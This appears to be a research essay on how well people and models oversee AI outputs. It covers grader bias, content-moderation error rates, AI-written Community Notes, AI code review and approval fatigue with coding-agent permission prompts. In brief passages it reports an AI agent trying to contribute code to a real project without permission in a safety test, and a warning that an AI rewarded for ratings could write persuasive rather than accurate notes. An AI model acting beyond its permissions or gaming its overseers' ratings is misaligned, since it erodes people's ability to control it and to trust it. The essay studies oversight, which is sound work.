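*Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?* compared two AI systems that analysed collections of documents on machine learning, hand surgery and defence policy. One worked in a single step, and the other followed a sequence of prompts that made it look for hidden assumptions, gaps and patterns. Model graders from three families all scored the multi-step system higher. Four experts judged the outputs without knowing which system had written them. Two preferred the single-step system because its output was more concrete and more careful with facts, one preferred the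 multi-step system, and one saw no real difference.

The graders gave the elaborate system its biggest advantage for making assumptions explicit, but the experts who preferred the simpler system found those assumptions obvious. A model can identify an unstated assumption but fail to detect that every hand surgeon takes it for granted. Four experts are too few to establish what experts in general would prefer, but they are enough to show that agreement among three graders is poor evidence of what a specialist will find useful. Without the rubric, graders from two model families still chose the elaborate system 96% of the time.

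Graders also miss specific mistakes. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), by researchers at Yale and IBM, tested 14 models as graders of AI research agents, which search for information and write reports. The researchers inserted one error into an agent's work, such as a claim its source didn't support, and two trained people confirmed the error. The best graders scored the original version higher than the damaged one for 46% of errors in reasoning, 55% of errors in using tools and 48% of errors in final reports.

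Chance performance on this test is below 50%, because equal scores counted as failures and a grader that noticed nothing would often give equal scores. The test had no human graders, and the people who confirmed the errors knew what to look for. Scoring the work step by step helped. GPT-5.4 detected 56% of reasoning errors this way and 37% when it scored the whole record at once. Newer models may do better, but a developer who knows only that a grader usually agrees with people can't tell how many errors of this kind it misses.

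### Reasoning shown to the grader

A carefully validated grader can still behave differently if the developer changes the information it receives alongside the output. In the restaurant experiment by Chen and colleagues, longer accounts of the recommender's checks made three of the five models reject more good recommendations, while two versions of Claude Opus changed much less. The researchers wrote these accounts from templates rather than using a model's actual reasoning.

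On average across the five models, 39% of good recommendations were rejected when they came with no account, and 60% when they came with a detailed one. In signal detection terms, sensitivity (the ability to tell good recommendations from bad) hardly changed, but the criterion (the threshold for accepting one) moved towards rejection. A validation sample graded without the accounts would therefore give the wrong error rate for a system that includes them.

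In about 60% of the wrong rejections, the stated reason was that a customer review didn't identify the restaurant it described. When the researchers added the restaurant's name to each review, this reason no longer appeared, and the worst model's rate of wrong rejections after the most elaborate account fell from 96% to 65%. That model's average reported confidence was 94% both when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and when it correctly accepted one, so routing decisions by confidence would not have sent its mistakes to a person.

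People who audit only flagged items would see more false alarms with a detailed account than with none. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are flawed and a grader behaves like the average of these five models. It would flag about 420 answers with no account and about 620 with a detailed one, but only about 50 of the flagged answers would be flawed in either case. Reviewers would find that most flags are false alarms, which gives them a reason to dismiss the next one quickly.

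A developer with too many flags to check by hand may automate the audit as well. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) reviews systems in which one model checks another's scores and explanations, and calls this faster and easier to scale than human checking. But developers need to validate the second model too, especially if it shares the first one's preferences.

Chen and colleagues had this problem on a small scale, because they used two models to classify the 934 reasons that graders gave for wrongly rejecting good recommendations. The two models agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.89. Two people then classified 103 of the reasons without seeing the models' labels or knowing which grader had written each reason. The two people's kappa was 0.87 with each other and between 0.71 and 0.76 with the models. Checking about a ninth of the reasons was enough to show that the models agreed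 with each other more than with people.

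## Content moderation and community notes: what platform records show

Large social media platforms in Europe have to publish the error rates of their moderation systems, while AI developers rarely have to disclose how often their model graders are wrong. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the platforms report every six months on what they removed, how well their automated systems performed and how users' complaints ended, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. They also file a *statement of reasons* in a public database whenever they remove or restrict something.

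Platform records cover hundreds of millions of real decisions, but they don't include how often human reviewers override the AI. The nearest substitutes are the share of removals made automatically, the stated error rates and the share of complaints that succeed.

### How many removals are automatic

TikTok removed around 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, as Social Media Today reports. On Facebook, the share was 81% in the first half of 2025 (19.3 million of 23.8 million removals), according to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). The Facebook average hides large differences between kinds of content, which are clear from Meta's counts:

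| Reason for removal | Removed automatically | Complaints per 100 removals | Complaints that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 99% | 4 | 27% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 14 | 55% |
| Cybersecurity | 91% | 3 | 94% |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 21 | 12% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 23 | 17% |
| Violence and incitement | 11% | 18 | 16% |
| All removals | 81% | 9 | 35% |

Spam made up almost half of all removals, and machines handled nearly all of it. People made most decisions about threats and bullying, where the same words can be a joke between friends or an attack on a stranger.

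The other 19% of removals may not have been independent human judgments. Meta's models select much of what reviewers see, and the report doesn't show whether reviewers saw a model's assessment before deciding.

The public database is even harder to interpret. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares eight platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 with the 630 million statements of reasons those platforms filed there. Each statement marks the decision as fully, partly or not automated. Facebook and Instagram marked no decisions as fully automated, although their own reports describe extensive automation. X marked nearly all of its decisions as not automated but made practically all of them on the day the content appeared, a combination the researchers consider implausible.

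Trujillo and colleagues want the EU to define these terms more clearly. Without a definition, a platform could call a removal "partly automated" because a person once judged a near-copy of the post or set the threshold. Almost any automated decision would then count as partly human.

### What the stated error rates measure

Since July 2025 platforms have had to use a common template that asks for three measures of their automated systems. *Accuracy* is the share of all decisions that were right, *precision* is the share of flagged items that really broke the rules, and *recall* is the share of rule-breaking items that the system caught. Trujillo and colleagues collected these figures:

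| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| YouTube, without ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Facebook's system could make many mistakes and still have an accuracy that rounds to 100%. Suppose 1,000 of a million posts break the rules. With Facebook's precision and recall, a system would catch 520 of them, miss 480 and wrongly remove about 22 harmless posts. It would still judge 99.95% of all posts correctly, because nearly all posts are harmless and it leaves them alone. YouTube's recall, taken literally, would mean its system missed more than 99% of what it should have caught, so YouTube may be measuring something different from the others.

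Precision also depends on who decides that a removal was wrong. Meta's 2025 report uses an "automation overturn rate", the share of automatic actions that Meta later reversed, and puts it at 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together. Meta acknowledges that some restored posts weren't removed in error and that some wrongly removed posts are never restored. TikTok (2023) wrote in an early report that the outcomes of users' appeals were the relevant measure of its automated systems, but by that measure a wrong removal counts as correct if nobody appeals.

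TikTok's recent figures would fit a measure of this kind. In the second half of 2025, it reversed its decision in 46.2% of 15.4 million complaints, according to Maynard's tabulation of official data in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*. Those roughly 7.1 million reversals equal 2.8% of the 259 million actions that TikTok reported taking on its own initiative. This is close to the 2.4% of flagged items that were wrongly flagged, as implied by TikTok's stated precision. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the complaints and the actions don't cover exactly the same decisions.

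Meta's overall overturn rate of 4.1% is lower than the rate for Facebook posts in all 24 languages listed in the same report. The rate for posts is 5.9% in Slovenian, 10.7% in English and 23.1% in Italian. The overall figure is probably lower because it also counts accounts. Facebook automatically closed 105 million of them in those six months, mostly under its rules on account integrity, and restored relatively few. The 23.1% rate is therefore more relevant to an Italian user whose post is removed.

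Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives an even smaller error rate, with wrongful removals making up less than 0.1% of all content produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. People produced hundreds of billions of items in that time, and 0.1% of 200 billion is 200 million. Readers can learn the risk to an average post from this rate, but little about how often a removal is wrong.

### Why a successful complaint is not an override

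Users have complained to platforms about 165 million moderation decisions since the Digital Services Act took effect, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). These complaints cover only decisions that someone noticed and disagreed with enough to contest. Reviewers in an ordinary queue see whatever the model sends them, so the 30% can't be taken as the rate at which they overrule it.

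Let *e* be the share of removals that are wrong and *p* the share of wrongly affected users who complain. If the platform restores everything it should and nothing else, then:

successful complaints as a share of removals = *e* × *p*

Facebook restored 786,034 items after user complaints, equal to about 3.3% of the 23.8 million it removed, though some complaints concerned earlier removals. This implies that 6.6% of removals were wrong if half of the wrongly affected users complained, or 33% if only one in ten did. Meta doesn't report what share of these users complained, so its figures are compatible with either rate.

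The reversal rate is also a poor way to compare kinds of content. Complaints about nudity succeeded 55% of the time, and those about hateful conduct 12%. The nudity model may have made more mistakes, or people who posted hateful material may have complained more often without good grounds. Or second reviewers may find it easier to recognise a breastfeeding photo than to contradict a colleague about an insult.

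Facebook also reduced the reach of 9 million posts as fact-checked misinformation, 78% of them automatically. It lifted the restriction after only 4.5% of complaints about these posts, compared with 56% for posts demoted for nudity. If the water post were one of the 9 million, its author would want to know whether anyone handling the complaints had looked at the evidence again or had only checked that a fact-check existed.

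The person deciding an appeal may also have information that wasn't available when the post was removed. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, reports in *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* that Meta received more than seven million appeals against hate speech removals in February 2024. Eight in ten of the users who appealed chose an option to explain the context. Of those, a third said the post was a joke and a fifth said they wanted to raise awareness. If a moderator restores a post because its author has explained the joke, the reversal doesn't show that the model's decision was unreasonable given the evidence available at the time.

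Sometimes no person reviews an appeal. After the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023, Meta temporarily lowered the confidence threshold at which its models removed content from the region. One model removed a video of the aftermath of a strike at Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza. The user appealed, and Meta's system automatically rejected the appeal based on a classifier score. The Oversight Board found that nobody at Meta had looked at the video at either stage.

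Platforms can also discourage complaints. In the second half of 2025, YouTube reversed its decision in 9.6% of complaints and issued 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints", according to Maynard. Many of those complaints may have been unfounded, but a user who fears suspension might not contest a wrong decision.

Users who lose can go to an independent dispute body. These bodies ruled against the platforms in 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025, according to the European Commission, and in 85.5% in the second half, according to Maynard's tabulation. Neither figure measures only platform errors. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) explains that the Centre finds for the user by default when a platform doesn't send the disputed content, and that it currently makes many such decisions. Users who win may still see no change, since Meta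 implemented only 32% of the decisions about Facebook in the first half of 2025.

### YouTube in spring 2020

Complaint figures are more informative when a platform suddenly changes how much it automates. In March 2020 the pandemic emptied YouTube's review offices, and the company let its systems remove more videos without human review. YouTube reported that August in a blog post, *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), that removals had risen from about 6 million in the first quarter to more than 11 million in the second. Appeals doubled, and the share that succeeded rose from 25% to 50%.

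The number of appeals and their success rate both doubled, so about four times as many videos were restored, even though removals had not quite doubled. Fewer than 3% of removals led to an appeal in the second quarter, so the restored videos were still only about 1.5% of those removed. Other people whose videos were wrongly removed may not have noticed or may have given up.

Some of the absent reviewers had probably been catching these mistakes, but YouTube also changed its thresholds at the same time. It accepted lower accuracy in sensitive areas such as violent extremism and child safety because it preferred removing too much to leaving harmful videos up. It also assigned extra staff to appeals. The results therefore reflect both fewer reviewers and a more aggressive policy, and we can't tell how much each contributed.

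### The rule that complaints need a person

Article 20 of the Digital Services Act lets users complain about a platform's decision for free. It requires qualified staff to supervise the decisions on these complaints and forbids platforms from making them "solely on the basis of automated means". This rule doesn't apply to the original removal. Virkkunen (2025) told the European Parliament in *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission* that the Act allows automated moderation and doesn't prescribe how many moderators a platform must employ.

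How much a person has to do is debatable. A strict reading requires someone to examine and decide each complaint, while a loose one lets staff supervise a system that rejects most complaints itself and look only at results that seem odd. In a middle arrangement, like the one in the water post, a model recommends rejecting the complaint and a person clicks "confirm". That would satisfy the rule's wording but leave the real decision with the model. European data-protection law has the same problem with its rule on automated decisions.

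Meta's 2025 report says the company employs people to comply with Article 20, but it doesn't say that a person decides each complaint. It does say that reviewers manually process every notice from users who report illegal content, and that a duplicate notice gets the same answer as the first. Complaints take a median of 0.9 hours on Facebook and Instagram. That includes any time in the queue, so a complaint that took the median time could have received one minute of a person's attention or all 54.

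Under Meta's plan for AI-first enforcement, people would decide appeals over disabled accounts, but it is less clear who would rule on an ordinary post. The European Commission has also preliminarily found that Meta's process for challenging moderation decisions doesn't comply with the Digital Services Act, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*.

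A regulator could test compliance directly by submitting pairs of complaints about the same removal, one with a decisive piece of context and one without it. If the platform rejects both kinds at the same rate, the staff are adding little, whatever their formal role. This would apply the counterfactual test from moral philosophy to compliance, and it would cost much less than auditing the models.

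### Reviewers who disagree

Human reviewers also disagree with one another, although everything above treats their review as the standard a model should meet. They disagreed about a speech in Pakistan's parliament in May 2023, in which a politician called for the "sacrifice" and "hanging" of public officials, including himself, during a political crisis. A news outlet posted the video on Facebook, where users shared it around 20,000 times.

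Meta's automated systems flagged the video 45 times as possible incitement to violence. Two human reviewers reached different decisions about whether it broke the rules. Meta then asked its policy and subject experts, who concluded that it could stay up. The Oversight Board consulted its own experts and agreed in *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024).

If Meta had stopped at the first reviewer, its records would have shown either a confirmed flag or an override, depending on who was on duty. The 45 flags weren't independent, since similar systems were presumably reacting to the same words. The later reviews were more useful because experts who understood Pakistani politics could recognise a figure of speech, especially from a man who had put himself on the list.

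*Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) compared three groups of judges and found the same kind of disagreement on a news site, AOL. An AI system there either publishes a comment and sends it to a moderator for checking or holds it until a moderator approves it. Of the ten rude or threatening comments examined, the AI published seven. Paid moderators allowed five and differed from the AI's initial treatment on four. In three of those four cases, they blocked a comment the AI had published.

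The researcher also had judgments of the same comments from 863 registered users. Their answers matched the AI's treatment 65% of the time and the moderators' decisions 54% of the time. The moderators made things worse by the users' standard, but they may have caught three violations of the site's rules. Ten comments picked as typical examples can't provide an override rate for the site, and users saw them without the surrounding conversation. But they do show that calculating such a rate would require deciding whose judgment counts.

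Automation can also spread one reviewer's mistake. A Meta reviewer wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to a bank of forbidden images, and matching software then removed copies across the platform. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% won. Yet Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the Oversight Board took up the case, so the software kept removing new copies even after appeals staff had restored others.

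### The case for automation, and a smaller workforce

Platforms automate partly because of the volume. If TikTok's 3,738 moderators for the EU had to check all 104 million removals from the first half of 2026, each would face about 220 a day, or roughly one every two minutes in an eight-hour shift. That would leave no time for users' reports, complaints or posts that turn out to be harmless. If a platform required human approval for every removal without hiring more people, moderators would mostly click to approve without reviewing the post.

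The work also harms many moderators psychologically, because they spend their days looking at violence, abuse and sexual exploitation. Meta acknowledges in its 2025 report that the job can be difficult, and lists counselling among the support its contractors must provide. A model that removes a known video of child abuse without showing it to another person prevents some of this harm, and little human judgment is lost when the file is an exact copy.

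The Oversight Board accepts that automation is essential at this scale but objects to relying on it alone where context matters. In one early case, a model had removed a Brazilian breast cancer campaign from Instagram because the pictures showed nipples, although the words "Breast Cancer" appeared in Portuguese at the top. Meta improved how its systems read text in images, and in one 30-day period this helped send human reviewers 2,500 posts that the systems would otherwise have removed. The board also wants platforms to tell users whether a person or a machine took down their post.

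Meta and TikTok employ fewer moderators than they used to. Meta cut its EU moderators to roughly 5,900 from about 7,700 in March 2026, in line with its stated plan to shift the work to AI, according to the newsletter writer Drecksler (2026). TikTok has lost about two fifths of its moderators since October 2024, when it had 6,354, although it added 64 in the first half of 2026.

Cutting moderators doesn't necessarily reduce the human judgment applied to difficult cases. If a platform cuts the people who confirmed obvious spam, the remaining staff could spend longer on threats and satire. If it cuts evenly across categories, each remaining reviewer has less time for the cases where a person is most useful. Data on the time spent per item in each category could show which happened, but headcounts can't.

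### Letting people decide where the model may act

A platform with too few reviewers has to choose which decisions to leave to a model. Confidence-based routing makes that choice using the model's own confidence. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022) proposed that people instead write rules for when to trust the model, which then acts alone only on items that fit a rule.

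For example, a moderator might find that a model reliably classifies comments that direct a particular slur at "you", but often misclassifies quotations of the same slur as abuse. The moderator could let the model remove the first kind and send the second kind to human reviewers. For claims like the one in the water post, a fact-checking team could let the model label copies of well-known hoaxes but forbid it to label anything about local services.

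Lai and colleagues built an interface for writing such rules and tested it in a randomised experiment on two sets of comments, one similar to the model's training data and one from a different source. The rules could improve on the model's performance. The second set matters because a model's confidence score is least reliable on unfamiliar material, where a person who reads some of the model's mistakes may still see a pattern.

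Nobody reviews individual comments under this arrangement, so each removal is a delegated judgment. But someone has examined the model's behaviour and chosen which judgments to delegate, which is more than a hurried reviewer does by confirming verdicts one at a time. The rules can become outdated as users invent new code words and the model changes. A rule that was sensible in January may protect the wrong comments by June, so someone has to keep sampling what the model removes under each rule.

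### When AI writes the note and people decide whether to show it

On X, people review the AI's notes before they appear. The Community Notes programme lets volunteers attach explanations to misleading posts, and since July 2025 it has also let AI systems write them. Only people can rate the notes, and X shows a note only if enough of them find it helpful. If nobody rates a note, the post stays as it was, whereas a post that Facebook's models have removed stays down unless someone restores it.

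A simple majority isn't enough. X's published algorithm looks for notes that people with different views both like, and it predicts each rating with this formula:

rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here *μ* is the average rating, *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater is, and *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints that the algorithm infers from past ratings. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for shared viewpoints. In the basic version, X shows a note if *i*ₙ reaches about 0.40.

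Suppose *μ* is 0.3 and two equally generous groups of raters stand at +1 and −1 on the scale. If one group rates a note 1 (helpful) and the other rates it 0, the formula gives *f*ₙ = 0.5 and *i*ₙ = 0.2, so the note stays hidden. If both groups rate it 1, *i*ₙ is 0.7 and X shows the note. The real algorithm adds penalties that pull these values towards zero, but works on the same principle.

An AI-written note on the water post would therefore need support from people who usually disagree, perhaps both critics and supporters of the mayor. This protects against partisan notes better than a single reviewer could, but it gives less protection against an error that both groups share. If the AI missed the utility's notice about suspended tests, raters on each side might find the confidently worded note and its link convincing and approve it.

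Raters also see a finished argument with its conclusion, the kind of display that led people to follow wrong verdicts in the fact-checking experiments. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025), some of whose authors are from X, warns that an AI rewarded for good ratings could learn to write persuasive notes instead of accurate ones, and that a large volume of AI notes could overwhelm the volunteers.

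An acceptance rate for AI notes would need to be interpreted as carefully as an override rate. Most notes written by people never appear either, often because too few volunteers rate them. A low rate could therefore mean that raters rejected the AI's notes or that too few people rated them. To tell which, X would have to count only notes that received enough ratings from both sides. It could also add a few notes with known errors to the queue, and withdraw any that raters were about to approve.

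## Code review and agent approvals: what developers accept

A Community Note stays hidden until enough people rate it helpful, and in most software projects a change stays out of the main code until somebody merges it. Before that point, developers who work with AI decide whether to act on an AI reviewer's comments and whether to merge a change that an AI has written or approved. If they use a coding agent, they also approve or refuse individual actions, such as running a command that deletes files. Accepting a comment usually takes more effort than approving a command, because the developer has to edit some code rather than just press a key.

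### Acting on a comment

The software company Atlassian ran an AI reviewer in more than 1,900 of its own code repositories over a year. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI reviewer wrote over 54,000 comments and that 38.7% of them led to a code change, compared with 44.5% of human comments.

Developers on GitHub were much less receptive to earlier tools. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) compared four AI reviewers with human reviewers in the same projects over the same period. Developers carried out at least one suggestion from 60% of the human comments, compared with 0.9% to 19.2% of the AI comments, depending on the tool. Tools that commented on particular lines had higher shares than those that commented on whole files.

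About 40% of the comments from the most widely used AI tool contained no specific suggestion for developers to act on. This explains only part of the gap, because even among comments that did make a specific suggestion, developers acted on about 25% of those from the best AI tool and 75% of those from people.

Atlassian filters out vague review comments before developers see them. One model checks each comment against the code, and another, trained on more than 50,000 earlier comments, removes those that seem unlikely to lead to a code change. This spares developers many unhelpful comments, but it may also remove correct warnings that are inconvenient to act on. For example, a comment that a design will fail under heavy load is less likely to produce a quick edit than one about a misspelt variable.

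Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, give much higher figures for three newer agents. Developers resolved 72.9% of Copilot's comments, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. However, "resolved" here means somebody closed the discussion, whether or not the code changed.

A changed line doesn't prove that anyone fixed the problem. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) gives the example of a function that should reject zero and negative numbers. A reviewer points out that it accepts −3. The developer reformats the file, which makes the comment "outdated" without changing what the function does. The next version rejects −3 but still accepts 0. A later version rejects both, but then an edit elsewhere in the program lets 0 through again.

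Alenezi simulated 441 problems of this kind. A rule that treated a comment as resolved once its lines had changed wrongly marked comments as resolved in 72.9% of the versions where the problem remained. (The match with Copilot's figure is a coincidence.) Alenezi built these cases to include partial and temporary repairs, so they don't show how often developers make such repairs.

A developer can also fix a real problem without judging whether the comment was right. Cynthia and colleagues found that the best predictor of whether a comment was resolved was whether it included replacement code, which GitHub lets a developer apply directly. Such comments may be clearer, but applying the code can also be quicker than working out whether it is needed.

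An ignored comment is no better as evidence that the developer used judgment. Of the 15,652 comments that developers left unresolved, 93% received no reply. The replies are more informative. The researchers read 470 of these discussions and found 112 in which the developer defended a deliberate choice and 67 in which the AI was wrong. One developer, who had evidently read the code, told an agent that the check it recommended was already there, four lines up. In another 114 discussions, the developer had accepted the advice without closing the thread, so the resolution rate counted some accepted comments as failures.

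### What the AI reviewer doesn't mention

Comment statistics cover only the defects an AI noticed. If the AI misses a defect, there is no comment to accept or reject, and a developer who relies on the AI makes an error of omission that leaves no record.

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 issues, including duplicated code, misleading documentation and logic errors, in 12 small programs. They then analysed 72 reviews by 29 experienced developers. For a third of the reviews, the developers started from scratch. For another third, they received a review by GPT-4, which they could edit or add to. For the rest, they received a review that identified every planted issue. The researchers had written this review themselves but presented it as automatic, to see how people would use a much better tool.

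| | No AI review | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | Usually 100% |
| Issues of any kind reported (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time per review (mean) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Confidence in the review, out of 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

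The developers kept an average of 89% of the issues GPT-4 reported. GPT-4 had found 42% of the planted issues by itself. If the developers had then searched for the remaining 58% as successfully as people did without help, they would have ended up with about 71%:

0.42 + 0.50 × 0.58 = 0.71

They ended up with 50%, no more than the developers who had started from nothing. GPT-4's extra comments were mostly minor. It missed serious errors, including the use of base 8 instead of base 16 in a program that converted numbers to hexadecimal.

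The calculation assumes that the issues GPT-4 missed were no harder to find than the others. If people and GPT-4 tend to find the same easy mistakes, even a careful developer would have added little to its list. But the locations of the comments suggest that GPT-4's review also affected where developers looked. Those who started from its review mostly stayed on the lines it had marked, while those without it looked in more varied places. On one program, three unaided reviewers reported eight issues on lines that only one of them commented on, while three reviewers who had GPT-4's review reported three such issues. A second human reviewer therefore adds less if both start from the same AI review.

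The AI review didn't save time either. Developers took 14 minutes longer with it, a difference that could be due to chance, but even developers with the complete review had to read each comment and check it against the code.

The experiment had 24 reviews in each group, so its results are compatible with GPT-4's review either halving or doubling the odds that a developer would find a planted issue. Current models would also find more of the issues themselves, but we can't infer from that whether developers would look any harder for the rest.

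Tufano and colleagues asked for replications, but none seems to have appeared. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) reports a related eye-tracking experiment, but its 32 participants had no AI review to distract them from other lines. They reviewed code that was either labeled as AI-written or unlabeled, and the label made them slower without changing how thoroughly they looked.

Existing comments can also help. In an earlier 85-participant experiment that Tufano and colleagues cite, seeing somebody else's comments helped people find certain kinds of bug they would otherwise have missed. Tufano and colleagues therefore suggest showing the AI's review only after the person has submitted their own. Deciding first in this way did little for the doctors listening to heart sounds, but it may work better here. The doctors gave up correct answers because the AI contradicted them, whereas a developer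 who has already written down a defect has less reason to delete it just because the AI didn't mention it.

### Merging what agents write

Developers increasingly review code that an AI has written. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines open-source projects for AI research and development on GitHub, where 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI use by June 2026. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without such traces, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with them.

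This gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, which suggests a few prolific AI users account for it. The review rate fell below 30% among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once. Most developers who use AI may therefore get their work reviewed about as often as other developers do, while a few may produce more than their colleagues can read.

Since early 2024, the number of human comments per thousand lines has also dropped, to 36% of its former level on AI-assisted pull requests and 46% on the rest. Some of that drop may come from longer code, since *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that AI-written code is more verbose. Three comments on a 100-line change work out to 30 per thousand lines, but only 15 if the same change takes 200 lines. AI reviewers may also be making comments that people used to make. At Atlassian, human-written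 comments fell by 35.6% after the company started using the AI reviewer, but that figure doesn't show how many of the missing comments the AI had made unnecessary.

Studies disagree about how often agents' pull requests succeed and how much effort they take to review. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, much of this research uses the same dataset but reaches opposite conclusions depending on which agents and projects it includes. The studies agree more that most agent-written pull requests receive no review. Researchers who looked at those merged without any comment couldn't explain the lack of comments by the quality of the code. If reviewers had merged only the better changes without comment, code quality should have explained at least part of it.

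Review time is also an unclear measure of how carefully developers review, since it could rise or fall whether they take more care or less. The median time to complete a pull request fell by 30.8% at Atlassian after it introduced its AI reviewer. At the company in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), the average rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes.

In the survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 46% of developers were often worried that over-reliance on AI leads to shallower review, which fits the fall in comments. About 45% frequently saw AI comments that the change's author never responded to, which fits the 93% of unresolved comments without a reply. But 56% also reported dismissing or flagging inaccurate AI comments. These findings are compatible, because a developer who flags one bad comment a week and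 ignores the other thirty can truthfully report flagging them. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), which also surveyed reviewers, warns that such answers are stated judgments, not observed behaviour. It lists controlled studies of automation bias in reviewing AI-written pull requests as future work.

Human review before a merge sometimes stops an agent. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, an AI agent tried to contribute code to a real software project without permission, and a human reviewer stopped it. One case doesn't show how often reviewers would succeed, but review before a merge gives them the best chance, because an outsider's change has no effect until someone responsible for the project accepts it.

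### Approving an agent's next step

Developers get approval requests from coding agents much more often than from pull requests. Claude Code used to ask by default before running a command or modifying a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of these prompts, and many develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention. Anthropic's later announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%.

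As with any low override rate, this could mean that most requests are harmless, such as rerunning the same test, or that people have stopped reading them. Anthropic tried to separate the two explanations with a seeded error. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and had them work with Claude Code in a test environment. At some point in each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what the evaluation was about. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command.

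This is strong evidence that many people approve without reading or without understanding what they read. Fatigue seems to be only part of the problem, though. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Even if fatigue caused the whole drop, a rested tester would still have approved about five out of six. Anthropic also doesn't state whether it randomized when the dangerous commands appeared. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

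Anthropic has an interest in the result, because it was promoting an automatic replacement for the prompts. The testers also had less to lose than ordinary users, since the code and the computer weren't theirs. A developer who might lose a week of work would probably look more closely. But people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them.

The same users who approve nearly every command reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. They may pay more attention to plans, or plans may more often contain something to object to. Either way, they are willing to disagree with the agent.

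Many users have stopped answering the prompts and openly left the judgment to the agent. Sixty-two percent have at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

### Tired reviewers and reviewers out of practice

Eric Brandwine, a senior engineer at Amazon Security, has argued that this kind of approval is bound to fail. He told the technology news site The Register that people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions start by doing a good job, then do an okay job, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job" (quoted in Hembree, 2026, *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*). He compared them to hospital staff who run to every alarm on their first day and stop responding after enough false ones.

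Anthropic's test supports the claimed decline but not the claimed good start. Hembree also points out that Amazon sells services for running AI agents and would sell more of them if customers didn't need a person to approve each step. Brandwine's alternative is to keep a named person responsible for everything an agent does, limit what the agent can access, and log its actions under its own identity as taken on behalf of its user. Responsibility gives that person a reason to set up the agent carefully. It won't stop a bad command that is already running, so Amazon also relies on automatic safeguards.

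*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer" in ways that go beyond tiredness. An agent's user must do their own job while following a plan, reading long records of the agent's actions and predicting what each step might break. Meanwhile, the agent does the work that used to keep the user's skills sharp. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an *irony of automation*, in which operators of a more capable system get less practice and are least prepared when it fails.

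They also describe a feedback loop. Developers of AI systems often treat a user's approval as a sign of success and train on it. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make the next user less likely to check. Atlassian's filter shows how this could start, since it selects comments that are likely to lead to a change, whether or not the change is good.

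The evidence for lasting loss of skill is weaker than the evidence for fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues cite developers' own accounts, research on other kinds of automation, and an early study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI. The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test happened within single sessions, so a break might have reversed it. To detect a lasting loss, researchers would have to test developers without AI, then test them again without it after they had used an agent for months.

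Breaks and rotation might restore reviewers' attention, but only regular work without AI would maintain their skill. Mitchell and colleagues recommend all three, along with having reviewers decide before seeing the AI's answer and planting known errors in an agent's output. They acknowledge that monitoring reviewers with planted errors is workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the results in performance reviews.

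They argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine gives people a page to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise one step of a plan already under way. Many Claude Code users have adapted by letting some commands skip approval, which is not reassuring. By June 2026, nearly half of those using it from the command line had written a rule allowing this, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

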